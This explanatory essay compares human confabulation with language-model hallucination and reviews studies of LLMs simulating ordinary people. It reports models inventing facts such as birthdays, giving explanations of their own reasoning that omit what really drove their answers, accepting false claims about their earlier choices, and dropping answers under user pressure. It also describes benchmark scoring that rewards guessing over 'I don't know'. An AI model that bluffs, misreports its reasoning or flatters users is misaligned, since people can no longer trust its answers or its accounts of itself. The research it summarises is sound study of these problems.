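Most chatbots don't state their confidence as a percentage unless asked, and this omission may not make users more careful. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements than on answers that express strong certainty. In their own experiment, bilingual speakers saw how a model began its answer to a hard geography question, for example with "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent. So although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese,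 the risk of trusting a wrong answer was about as high as in English.

Overconfidence can leave people worse off even when advice makes them more accurate. Sun and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of someone who decides how much to invest based on how likely they think they are to be right. Better answers raise the expected return, but an overconfident person invests too much, and the loss from overinvesting can exceed the gain from being right more often.

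## Confabulation of facts and of reasons

Henry, who explained his four children by saying that they were adopted, was filling a gap in his memory rather than repeating a popular myth. Language models also give answers that nobody ever wrote down, and researchers have a fairly good statistical explanation for why. It is harder to say whether models have much in common with Henry, or with people in general when they give reasons for their own answers.

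### Opinions about an invented law

People with healthy memories fill gaps too. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans whether they agreed with repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act. No such act existed, but about a third of people gave an opinion. That fell to about one in ten when the interviewer began by offering the option of having no opinion.

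People seem to work out their answers from the clues they have. Those who gave Bishop an opinion split about evenly. The Washington Post repeated the question in 1995 but attributed the idea of repeal to President Clinton. This time 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats agreed with Clinton while Republicans didn't, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a British repeat by the polling company YouGov, which found 9% for repeal and 9% against.

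Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that British people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer opinions on fictitious issues, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely. Interest had a larger effect when the interviewer asked about it first, perhaps because people who have just claimed to follow politics don't want to admit ignorance. Sturgis and Smith conclude that respondents guess what the question probably means and answer according to their party loyalties, rather than choosing an answer at random.

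This is at most a mild form of confabulation. A Democrat who agrees with Clinton about an unfamiliar law is taking a reasonable shortcut and hasn't claimed to know what the law says. Claiming to recognise something that doesn't exist is closer to invention. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) used such claims to measure self-enhancement separately from ability. People rate how familiar they are with a list of items, some of which are fictitious. Researchers then calculate how well each person distinguishes real items from fictitious ones and how much familiarity they claim overall.

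In a simplified version of this scoring, suppose that Ann claims to know 70% of the real items and 30% of the fictitious ones, while Ben claims to know 50% and 10%. Both distinguish real items from fictitious ones equally well, with a gap of 40 points. Ann's average is 50% and Ben's is 30% because she is readier to say that she knows things, although she is no better informed than he is.

### Why models invent facts

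For OpenAI's paper on hallucination, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. A person with a mistaken belief about the date would probably have given the same one each time.

The paper explains such errors by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and recognising them. A model that writes only valid statements has, in effect, rejected all the invalid ones it could have written, so writing is in a sense the harder task. To make this exact, the researchers imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. If *E* is the number of possible errors, the model "accepts" a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*.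 Then

share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share it misclassifies − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a kind of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that they really make up. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model could improve its predictions by correcting any such difference.

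If the training text contains nothing about a person's birthday, the best the model can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model accepts no date because 1/365 is below it. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid statements wrongly, for an error rate of 50%, since valid statements make up half the test. By the formula, at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the dates it writes will be wrong, which matches the error rate of a model that guesses evenly among 365 dates.

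To estimate how often a model will face such a gap, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, but their number helps estimate how many it never saw.

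If *s* is the share of statements about facts that appear once and *N* is the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

With 100 million birthday statements, *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 18%. With only one million statements, the lower bound falls to about 8%, because the third term is larger. The usual summary, that a base model will get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong, is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of text.

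This argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, so it explains invented birthdays but not the 10% myth, which a model can learn from its training text. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory excludes myths by definition, because it counts as a fact anything that the source of the training text could contain (*Innovation*, 2026). This definition is convenient for proofs but useless for comparing models with people. If a model were trained on a forum full of people who believed a myth, repeating the myth would count as stating a fact, and contradicting it with a truth that appeared nowhere on the forum would count as hallucinating.

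Models also make some errors that don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there are two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter before answering and correctly counted one.

A base model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text very badly. The researchers conclude that hallucination is unavoidable only for base models that predict text well. A developer could build a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and declines everything else.

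### Guessing in exams and surveys

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point more than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that OpenAI's researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

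They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, with *t* stated in the instructions. Guessing then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. Somebody who is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, and should say "I don't know".

The researchers compare models with students who bluff in exams. Both have the same incentive, but a student who bluffs usually knows it, and will stop once the exam is over and a wrong answer would be embarrassing. How much test scoring affects a model depends on how far its developer trains and selects models to do well on tests, and we can't infer that from the argument about expected points.

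The people who gave opinions on the Public Affairs Act were not being scored on their answers. Their interviewer treated the act as real, and most of them stopped inventing opinions when they had an easy way to decline. DeepSeek-V3 could also decline, since its instructions were to give the birthday only if it knew, and it still answered in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to show a general difference between people and models, but offering an explicit "don't know" option is a simple way to test for one.

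The Public Affairs Act would make a poor test for a model, because the training text contains articles explaining the hoax. A researcher could instead invent a new law, ask about it with and without a "no opinion" option, and attribute the proposal to different politicians. If a model resembled the Americans in these polls, it would give an opinion roughly a third of the time without the option and a tenth of the time with it, and its answers would depend on the politician's party.

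One small study has tested whether a language model claims to know things that don't exist. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave a GPT model the over-claiming questionnaire, which includes fictitious words such as "choraline". The model scored perfectly in the first two sessions, so the measure was dropped. It did better than the people who claim to know such words. But two sessions with one model are little evidence, and the questionnaire had been in print for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

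The questionnaire also tests only recognition, which OpenAI's argument suggests is the easier task. A model that correctly denies knowing a word might still invent facts when a question assumes the thing exists. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks a model for a program that uses a "hypothetical" library called FastJSON. The model reasonably writes the program, but adds that the library is significantly faster than the standard one. An over-claiming test for models should therefore ask them to write about fictitious things, as well as asking whether they are familiar with them.

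### The reasons people give

People also invent reasons for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported an experiment in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

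In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing the related pair raised the share who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%, on average across eight such cues. When asked for a reason, almost none of the students mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

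Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause somebody to act as they did, without observing their own minds. Their best evidence is an experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read the passage without its description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description did not change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Since both groups gave nearly the same account, those who had read the description probably didn't get theirs by observing their own reactions.

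These results don't show that any particular person was wrong. If a cue raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have done so anyway, and some of their mothers really did use it. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about. For example, a shopper may know that the stockings felt soft without knowing what made them feel softer than the others.

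Patients with a split brain have had surgery that cuts the main connection between the brain's two halves, usually to treat epilepsy. Researchers can control what each half knows. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw and a snowy scene, so that the half of his brain that controlled speech saw only the claw. He then pointed to a chicken with one hand and to a shovel with the other. He had chosen the shovel to go with the snow, but the half that controlled speech had no access to that reason, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

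Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that healthy people do something similar. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different.

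Their reasons for choices they had not made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair, which can't have been the reason for choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so they had kept some trace of their real choice. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness". The same group later switched samples of jam and tea, and people noticed no more than half of the switches, even when the jam flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

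### The reasons models give

A model can also give a reason that leaves out what determined its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell. Their written reasoning supported (A) but almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples. Like the students who said "Tide", the models had been shown what influenced them but gave a more respectable reason instead.

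Researchers can look for the real cause inside a model, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their students. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned its explanation from such text, although it had learned to add by a different method.

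So models, like people, seem to give the standard explanation for an answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a more general version of this result. Models' descriptions of their own behaviour were highly consistent (0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but each description fitted other models about as well as the model that gave it. Similarly, the students who had not read about the crib could describe its supposed effect as well as those who had. Giving the models a deniable way to answer didn't improve their descriptions, so they don't seem to have been withholding better ones.

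Sometimes a model explains a choice that it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they then asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. The text before that question was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and had no particular choice to remember. Once it had named an option, its explanations supported that option. But when the researchers wrote a secret choice into the text beforehand, the model assigned about 99.9% probability to that choice, and when they also supplied a reason, it gave that reason.

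Johansson's participants had preferred one of the faces, even if they then defended the other. A person who secretly picks a number has also made a choice that they can later report correctly or incorrectly. The model in the first version of the experiment had nothing to report, so it was explaining an event that had not happened.

### Choice blindness in people and models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in people and models. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs of AI-written answers and gave reasons for some of their choices. Four times for each person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps.

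To explain why Lucifer is called the morning star, one person chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The person praised it as specific and accurate. But people agreed with the labels already attached to the pairs only 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that many preferences were weak or careless.

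Wu then gave 15 models 200 pairs of answers each. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu congratulated it on preferring the other one and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models almost always objected. The other six accepted the false statement in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

| Participants | What happened after the choice | Swaps they failed to notice or accepted |
|---|---|---|
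| 120 people choosing faces | Experimenter handed over the rejected photograph | 87% |
| 50 people choosing AI answers | Page showed the rejected answer | 91% |
| Nine of 15 models | Message named the rejected answer | 1.5% or less |
| Six of 15 models | Message named the rejected answer | 4.1% to 33% |

The models had an advantage because their original choice and their reasons for it were still in the conversation, so they only had to compare the new message with the earlier text. The people could no longer see the answer they had chosen, and would surely have done better with a written record of it.

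Wu partly removed this advantage by having the models state their choice in one word, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, although Wu's summary describes a surge from near zero to over 50%. It fell in one model, and six still objected nearly every time. Removing the record completely wouldn't make the test fairer, because a model has no other memory of its earlier answer.

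Models changed their answers much more often when the message disagreed with them. When it correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. So a model can abandon its choice without being misled about what it chose. People also give in to pushy friends, but nobody was pressing the people who defended the wrong photograph to change their minds.

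### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Writers disagree about what to call a model's inventions, and each name suggests a different process. The usual word, hallucination, fits least well, because it means seeing or hearing something that isn't there, and a model that invents a birthday hasn't misperceived anything. OpenAI's researchers use the word but point out that the human experience is fundamentally different.

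Confabulation is a better term because it means filling a gap without intending to deceive. Sui and colleagues argued for the comparison with human confabulation in 2024, after finding that models' false answers were more story-like and coherent than their true ones. They linked this to the human habit of using stories to make sense of things. But any invented account can be tidier than the truth because it doesn't have to fit awkward facts, so we can learn little from the resemblance about how a person or a model produced it.

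The comparison with Henry also fails in one respect. Henry seems to have had no idea that anything was missing. But a base model that gives every possible birthday a probability of 1/365 contains a very good indication that it doesn't know the answer, even though it then writes a single date. OpenAI's researchers cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are right. This makes the model seem a little more like the bluffing student, though we have no good reason to think it is aware of bluffing.

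DeVilling prefers the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings makes models indifferent to truth in this sense, because raters reward answers that are fluent and helpful. The model doesn't need to intend anything, since the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are true.

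This describes the tone of many answers well. As DeVilling points out, a model's hidden probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but if every answer is worded "The answer is X", the reader can't tell which ones to doubt. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express confidence.

It is less convincing as an explanation of why models invent facts. OpenAI's argument applies to base models, which invent birthdays before anyone has rated their answers. DeVilling also says that truth has no effect on the reward, which is too strong. Raters can mark down a myth they recognise, and developers reward correct answers directly in mathematics and programming. Assistants accept fewer misconceptions than base models, which would be surprising if truth had no effect on their training. The reward favours truth least when raters can't tell whether an answer is true,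 as with an obscure birthday, and Frankfurt's term fits best there.

Human confabulation has several causes. Henry had a damaged memory. People who overclaim are protecting or improving their image, and people who discuss an invented law are partly going along with an interviewer. A model can behave similarly in each case for other reasons. It may invent a birthday because the real one never appeared in its training text, and it may give in to a user because raters liked agreeable answers.

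Self-image is the hardest of these to rule out. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see the answer it had given earlier. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed that earlier answer to another model. The model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. A person who behaved like this would seem to be defending their pride, but a model could learn the same behavior without having any pride, because it is trained to continue text by people, who defend what they have said more than what others have said.

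## Asking a model to answer as an ordinary person

The simplest way to get an assistant to make the errors ordinary people make is to tell it to answer as someone who would make them. A persona prompt can change an assistant's tone, its opinions and how confident it sounds, sometimes in stereotyped ways, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

Suppose a prompt describes a 67-year-old retired bus driver and asks for the melting point of aluminium. To answer as he would, the model needs to know more than the correct figure, 660°C. It has to judge that he probably doesn't know it, and produce the kind of guess he would make instead. Its training text contains many pages that give the correct figure and presumably very few that record what bus drivers guess. Post-training has also rewarded correct figures. The right answer can therefore remain the most probable one, whoever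 the prompt describes.

### Hyper-accuracy

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reran four classic experiments with simulated participants, each identified only by a title and a surname, such as Ms. Olson. Three of the experiments came out much as they had with people, at least with the largest model. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, for example, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give electric shocks until the end of the series, as did 75 of 100 simulated participants.

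The fourth experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people being wrong in different directions so that their errors cancel out. In 1907 Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds out. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With the newest model in their main comparison, most participants gave exactly the right answer to every question, including the one about aluminium, so there were few errors to cancel out.

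Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion, meaning that simulated people answer factual questions correctly far more often than real people do. Earlier GPT models didn't seem to have the problem, so the researchers suspected that it came from the post-training that makes models more truthful. This is one reason to consider base models as an alternative. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a story in which five-year-old Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice overhears that the moon is 238,900 miles away, divides by 60 miles an hour on her fingers and toes, and correctly gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

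Simulated people can also agree too much on questions that have no right answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, leaving too little variation to analyse. For example, the model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in every run, while people split about evenly. Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if they had correct answers.

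Varying the persona made no difference in the one case Park and colleagues tried. They gave the model random combinations of age, race, religion, gender and education, then asked whether it was permissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The model answered no in all 982 runs, compared with 83% of people in a large earlier study. Some of its uniform answers, however, depended on the order of the options. In almost every run, the model called itself strongly conservative, but when the order was reversed, it called itself strongly liberal in almost every run, because it was choosing whichever option came last. Uniformity is therefore a separate fault from hyper-accuracy, since a model can give uniform answers that reflect no knowledge of the question.

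### Savings accounts and reading tests

Both of those studies used models that are now old, but hyper-accuracy has persisted. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a large European survey on ageing. One set of simulations used only each person's country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. A second set also used the person's other survey answers, about 175 of them. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that they could run on their own machines, as the survey's privacy rules required.

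One survey question supposes that you have €2,000 in an account that earns 10% interest a year, and asks how much you will have after two years. The first year's interest is €200, which makes €2,200. The second year's interest is 10% of that, or €220, so the answer is

€2,000 × 1.10 × 1.10 = €2,420.

A common mistake is to add €200 twice and answer €2,400. This calculation uses simple interest, so it leaves out the €20 that the first year's interest earns in the second year.

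The simulated people with only demographic profiles gave the correct answer, €2,420, nearly 100% of the time. Garzón and colleagues found a total variation distance of 0.58 between the simulated and real answers, meaning that 58% of one group's answers would have to change for the two sets of percentages to match. This implies that only about 42% of the real respondents answered correctly.

The longer profiles reduced the distance to 0.37, and some of these simulated people made the simple-interest mistake. But they were still too accurate, and they failed to reproduce the "don't know" answers that real people gave. The longer profiles also only slightly improved predictions of each person's answer, from 0.23 to 0.28 on a score where 1 is perfect. A conventional statistical model trained on real answers to the question reached 0.42. The same hyper-accuracy appeared on two financial questions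 from a different European survey. One was whether a gift of €1,000 in a year's time would buy less than it would today if inflation was 2%.

Without "don't know" answers, researchers can't use a simulation to find out how many people are confidently wrong and how many realize they don't know. The difference matters because a saver who doesn't know how interest works may ask for advice, while one who is sure that the answer is €2,400 has no reason to.

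Hyper-accuracy applies to skills as well as facts. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used a reading test whose text contains the information pupils need, so a wrong answer usually comes from how the pupil read it. They had about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always answer correctly.

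| Who answered | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Pupils | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |

The stronger OpenAI model resembled the pupils less than the weaker one did, and the same was true of the two Gemini models. Pupils' scores also varied widely, while nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to the maximum. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models did, by one measure, although its average was 31 points too low. Writing the instructions in Norwegian didn't fix the problem.

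### Knowledge that leaks into opinions

A wrong total on a savings question is easy to detect because the right answer is known. But market researchers mostly ask for opinions, and a rating of 5 out of 7 for a food supplement can't be marked right or wrong. A model simulating a shopper who has never heard of the supplement might still rate it well because the model's training data described its benefits. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowledge leakage" for simulated answers that draw on knowledge the real person could not have.

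To detect it, Lee and colleagues gave each obscure real item an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The twins work much like the fictitious items in the over-claiming questionnaire, except that here they supply a baseline for ratings. A simulated person who is answering without knowledge of the real item should rate it and its twin about equally. Lee and colleagues did this for 178 items in six areas, from skincare to civic organisations, using five current models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families.

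Lee and colleagues asked simulated people whether they knew a real item that the prompt said they had never heard of. In 96 attempts on each of two models, the simulated person never claimed to know it. But items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and the gap was clearly above zero in all five models. Asking a simulated person what they know is therefore a poor check on what influences their answers.

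The gap is modest compared with the effect a persona can have. In a version of the experiment without the sentence about never having heard of the item, expert personas rated the well-regarded real items 5.51 on average, while low-knowledge personas rated them 3.89. The low-knowledge personas still rated the real items above their invented twins, which averaged 3.37.

For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero, which might suggest that nothing leaked. In fact, two opposite effects were cancelling out. Lee and colleagues separate them by assuming that familiarity raises the ratings of good and bad items equally, while knowledge of an item's record raises one and lowers the other by the same amount:

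familiarity = (gap for good items + gap for bad items) / 2

knowledge of the record = (gap for good items − gap for bad items) / 2.

Household chemicals with a good record scored 0.285 above their twins, and those with a bad record scored 0.565 below them. That gives an effect of −0.14 for familiarity and +0.43 for the record, so the ratings mostly reflected facts that the simulated person had no way of knowing. Brands with good records scored 0.505 above their twins and those with bad records scored 0.631 above, which gives +0.57 for familiarity and −0.06 for the record. The models seem to have favoured real brands whatever their record. These breakdowns use at most 16 pairs of each kind per area, so the exact figures are uncertain.

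The study has no human comparison, so it can't show how much simulated shoppers differ from real ones. Real shoppers who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to the invented Psyllyer humb, because they know that husks come from plants. Similarly, a hazardous chemical's name may sound more hazardous than that of its invented counterpart. Lee and colleagues matched the names on several features, but imperfectly. Their results do show that telling a model to be ignorant doesn't make it treat real and invented items equally.

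### Simulated students who drop their mistakes

Even when a simulated person makes a mistake, it may not reflect something they believe. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column gets 63 for 182 − 125, instead of 57. If her teacher explains borrowing, she may see the problem and correct it. If the teacher talks about some other mistake, or says only that 63 is wrong, she still has the faulty rule, and applying it again gives 63.

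Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students behave like this. They gave seven models a mathematics problem and a wrong answer that follows from a known misconception, and told them to play the student who had given it. The student then received one of three kinds of feedback: targeted feedback on the real misconception, feedback on a different one from the same area of mathematics, or a bare statement that the answer was wrong. If the shares of students who switch to the correct answer are *F*ₜ, *F*ₘ and *F*ᵍ respectively, then

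selective flip score = *F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*ᵍ) / 2.

A student who gave up the mistake only when the feedback addressed it would score 1. One who gave it up equally often after any feedback would score 0. Four of the models produced these results on arithmetic problems:

| Model | Feedback on the real misconception | Feedback on a different one | Told only that it's wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
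| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | +0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | +0.02 |

Prompting the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. The models that most often found the right answer without useful feedback distinguished least between the three kinds of feedback.

These results suggest that the models were only acting out the error. The misconception explained only the simulated student's first answer, which the researchers had supplied. Somebody who knows only the faulty subtraction rule can't get from "63 is wrong" to 57, except by luck or by discovering a better rule. But when told only that their answer was wrong, five of the seven models switched to the correct one more than nine times in ten, presumably by solving the problem properly, which they could have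 done from the start. One large Qwen model was given feedback about the wrong misconception, yet it explained its correction by saying that absolute values can't be negative. Only the targeted feedback made that point, so the model had evidently solved the problem again for itself.

The prompt gave the models a wrong answer without the reasoning behind it, so they may never have had a misconception to keep. Do and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing a version in which the model first had to explain its wrong answer. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that fitted the intended misconception, but they still abandoned it after almost any feedback.

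The experiment included no children, so we don't know what score real pupils would get. Some would surely find their own mistake when told to try again, particularly if it was only a slip. But people often keep and defend their errors, as Studdiford and Lupyan's participants did. A trainee teacher who practised on these simulated students could come to think that any correction works, and would learn little about diagnosing why a pupil is wrong.

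### Taking knowledge away

Telling a model to ignore what it knows works badly, so some researchers try to restrict what it can use. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, built a simulated reader to estimate how much people learn from science news without recruiting new readers for every article. They built it in steps and recorded the effect of each step. For comparison, 30 science and engineering undergraduates answered 180 questions on 30 research topics, before and after reading about each topic. Every question had an "I do not know" option.

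| Who answered | Correct | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| + mixture of personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| + limited memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| + "don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Full simulator | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

The first step replaced a single average reader with five types, including a "heavy abstainer" who picks "don't know" unless the answer is obvious and a "confident guesser" who rarely picks it. Soós and colleagues derived the types from how the 30 students had answered, and used each in proportion to how common it was. Although the personas' instructions are elaborate, with one telling the model that a key detail often gets corrupted in its memory, this step lowered the share of correct answers by less than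 two percentage points.

In the second step, the model wrote a short note of what the reader would remember from an article, then answered from the note without seeing the article again. This actually removes information, and it had about nine times the effect of the personas. But it can't remove knowledge the model had before reading the article, and even the full simulator had too much of that knowledge.

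Next, the researchers let the model answer "don't know". Correct answers fell by about 25 percentage points, and wrong answers fell from 22.4% to 8.5%. The simulated readers were now wrong about a fifth as often as the students. This version might be the least useful of all for studying misconceptions, since it produces hardly any.

In the fourth step, the model estimated how likely a reader of this kind was to choose each option, including "don't know". A program then picked one option at random according to those probabilities, so a wrong answer with a 40% probability would be picked about 40% of the time. Earlier, when the model had to name a single answer, it could leave out a wrong one that was nearly as likely. The fourth step brought wrong answers back up to 31.0%.

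The full simulator adds further rules, such as first asking whether the topic would be familiar to the reader. Its rate of correct answers was 39.1%, slightly further from the human rate of 35.2% than the previous version's 38.2%, although Soós and colleagues say that the full simulator matches the human rate most closely. They also tuned its settings to the same students' answers, which accounts for some of its agreement with them.

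### Why the right totals are not enough

Suppose that Carla answers a physics question correctly and a health question wrongly, while David does the reverse. A simulator swaps them.

| | Physics question | Health question |
|---|---|---|
| Real Carla | right | wrong |
| Real David | wrong | right |
| Simulated Carla | wrong | right |
| Simulated David | right | wrong |

In both versions, half of all answers are right, half the people get each question right, and each person gets one question right. Yet the simulator predicts every individual answer incorrectly. A teacher who relied on the simulator would explain physics to Carla, who already understands it.

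The reader simulator fails at an easier test, which is to match each question's percentages without regard to who gave which answer. Soós and colleagues measured the mismatch between people's answers and the simulator's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ),

where *P*ᵢ is the share of people who gave answer type *i* (correct, wrong or "don't know") and *Q*ᵢ is the simulator's share. It is zero when the shares are identical. Between direct answering and the version with stated probabilities, the divergence for the overall totals fell from 4.95 to 0.02. For single questions it fell only from 5.10 to 1.93. Measured question by question, the share of correct answers was still off by 33 percentage points on average, although the overall share was off by only three.

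Some of this is chance, because there were 30 students and only ten read about a given topic in any one format. Still, the simulator seems to have made too many errors on some questions and too few on others, and these happened to balance. Drawing answers at random can produce the right number of mistakes without any information about which questions people get wrong, much like the model that states a myth in 60% of samples regardless of who believes it.

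A simulator of this kind can still help with coarse choices. Soós and colleagues used theirs to select training examples for a model that writes science news. People who read that model's articles gained 78% of the marks they could have gained, compared with 72% for readers of a strong competing system's articles. But the simulator was poor at predicting which topics people would learn more about, and Soós and colleagues recommend using it only during development, before a test with people.

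Balog and Bakken found a similar gap between totals and questions when they limited simulated pupils' memory. In one version, the model noted four facts from the text and then answered every question from those notes. In another, it looked for two facts relevant to each question. They based these limits on research about how much people can hold in mind at once. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were typical:

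| Simulated pupils | Distance from pupils' average score | Correlation with how hard pupils found each question |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 27.9 points | 0.24 |
| Four facts from the whole text | 3.7 points | 0.30 |
| Two facts for each question | 23.8 points | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |

The four-fact version gets the average nearly right, but it is worse than random guessing at predicting which questions pupils find hard. Guessing probably does well because pupils did worst on questions where they had to tick every correct box, which are also the hardest to get right by guessing. The two-fact version is slightly better than guessing at predicting difficulty, but its simulated pupils still get far too many questions right.

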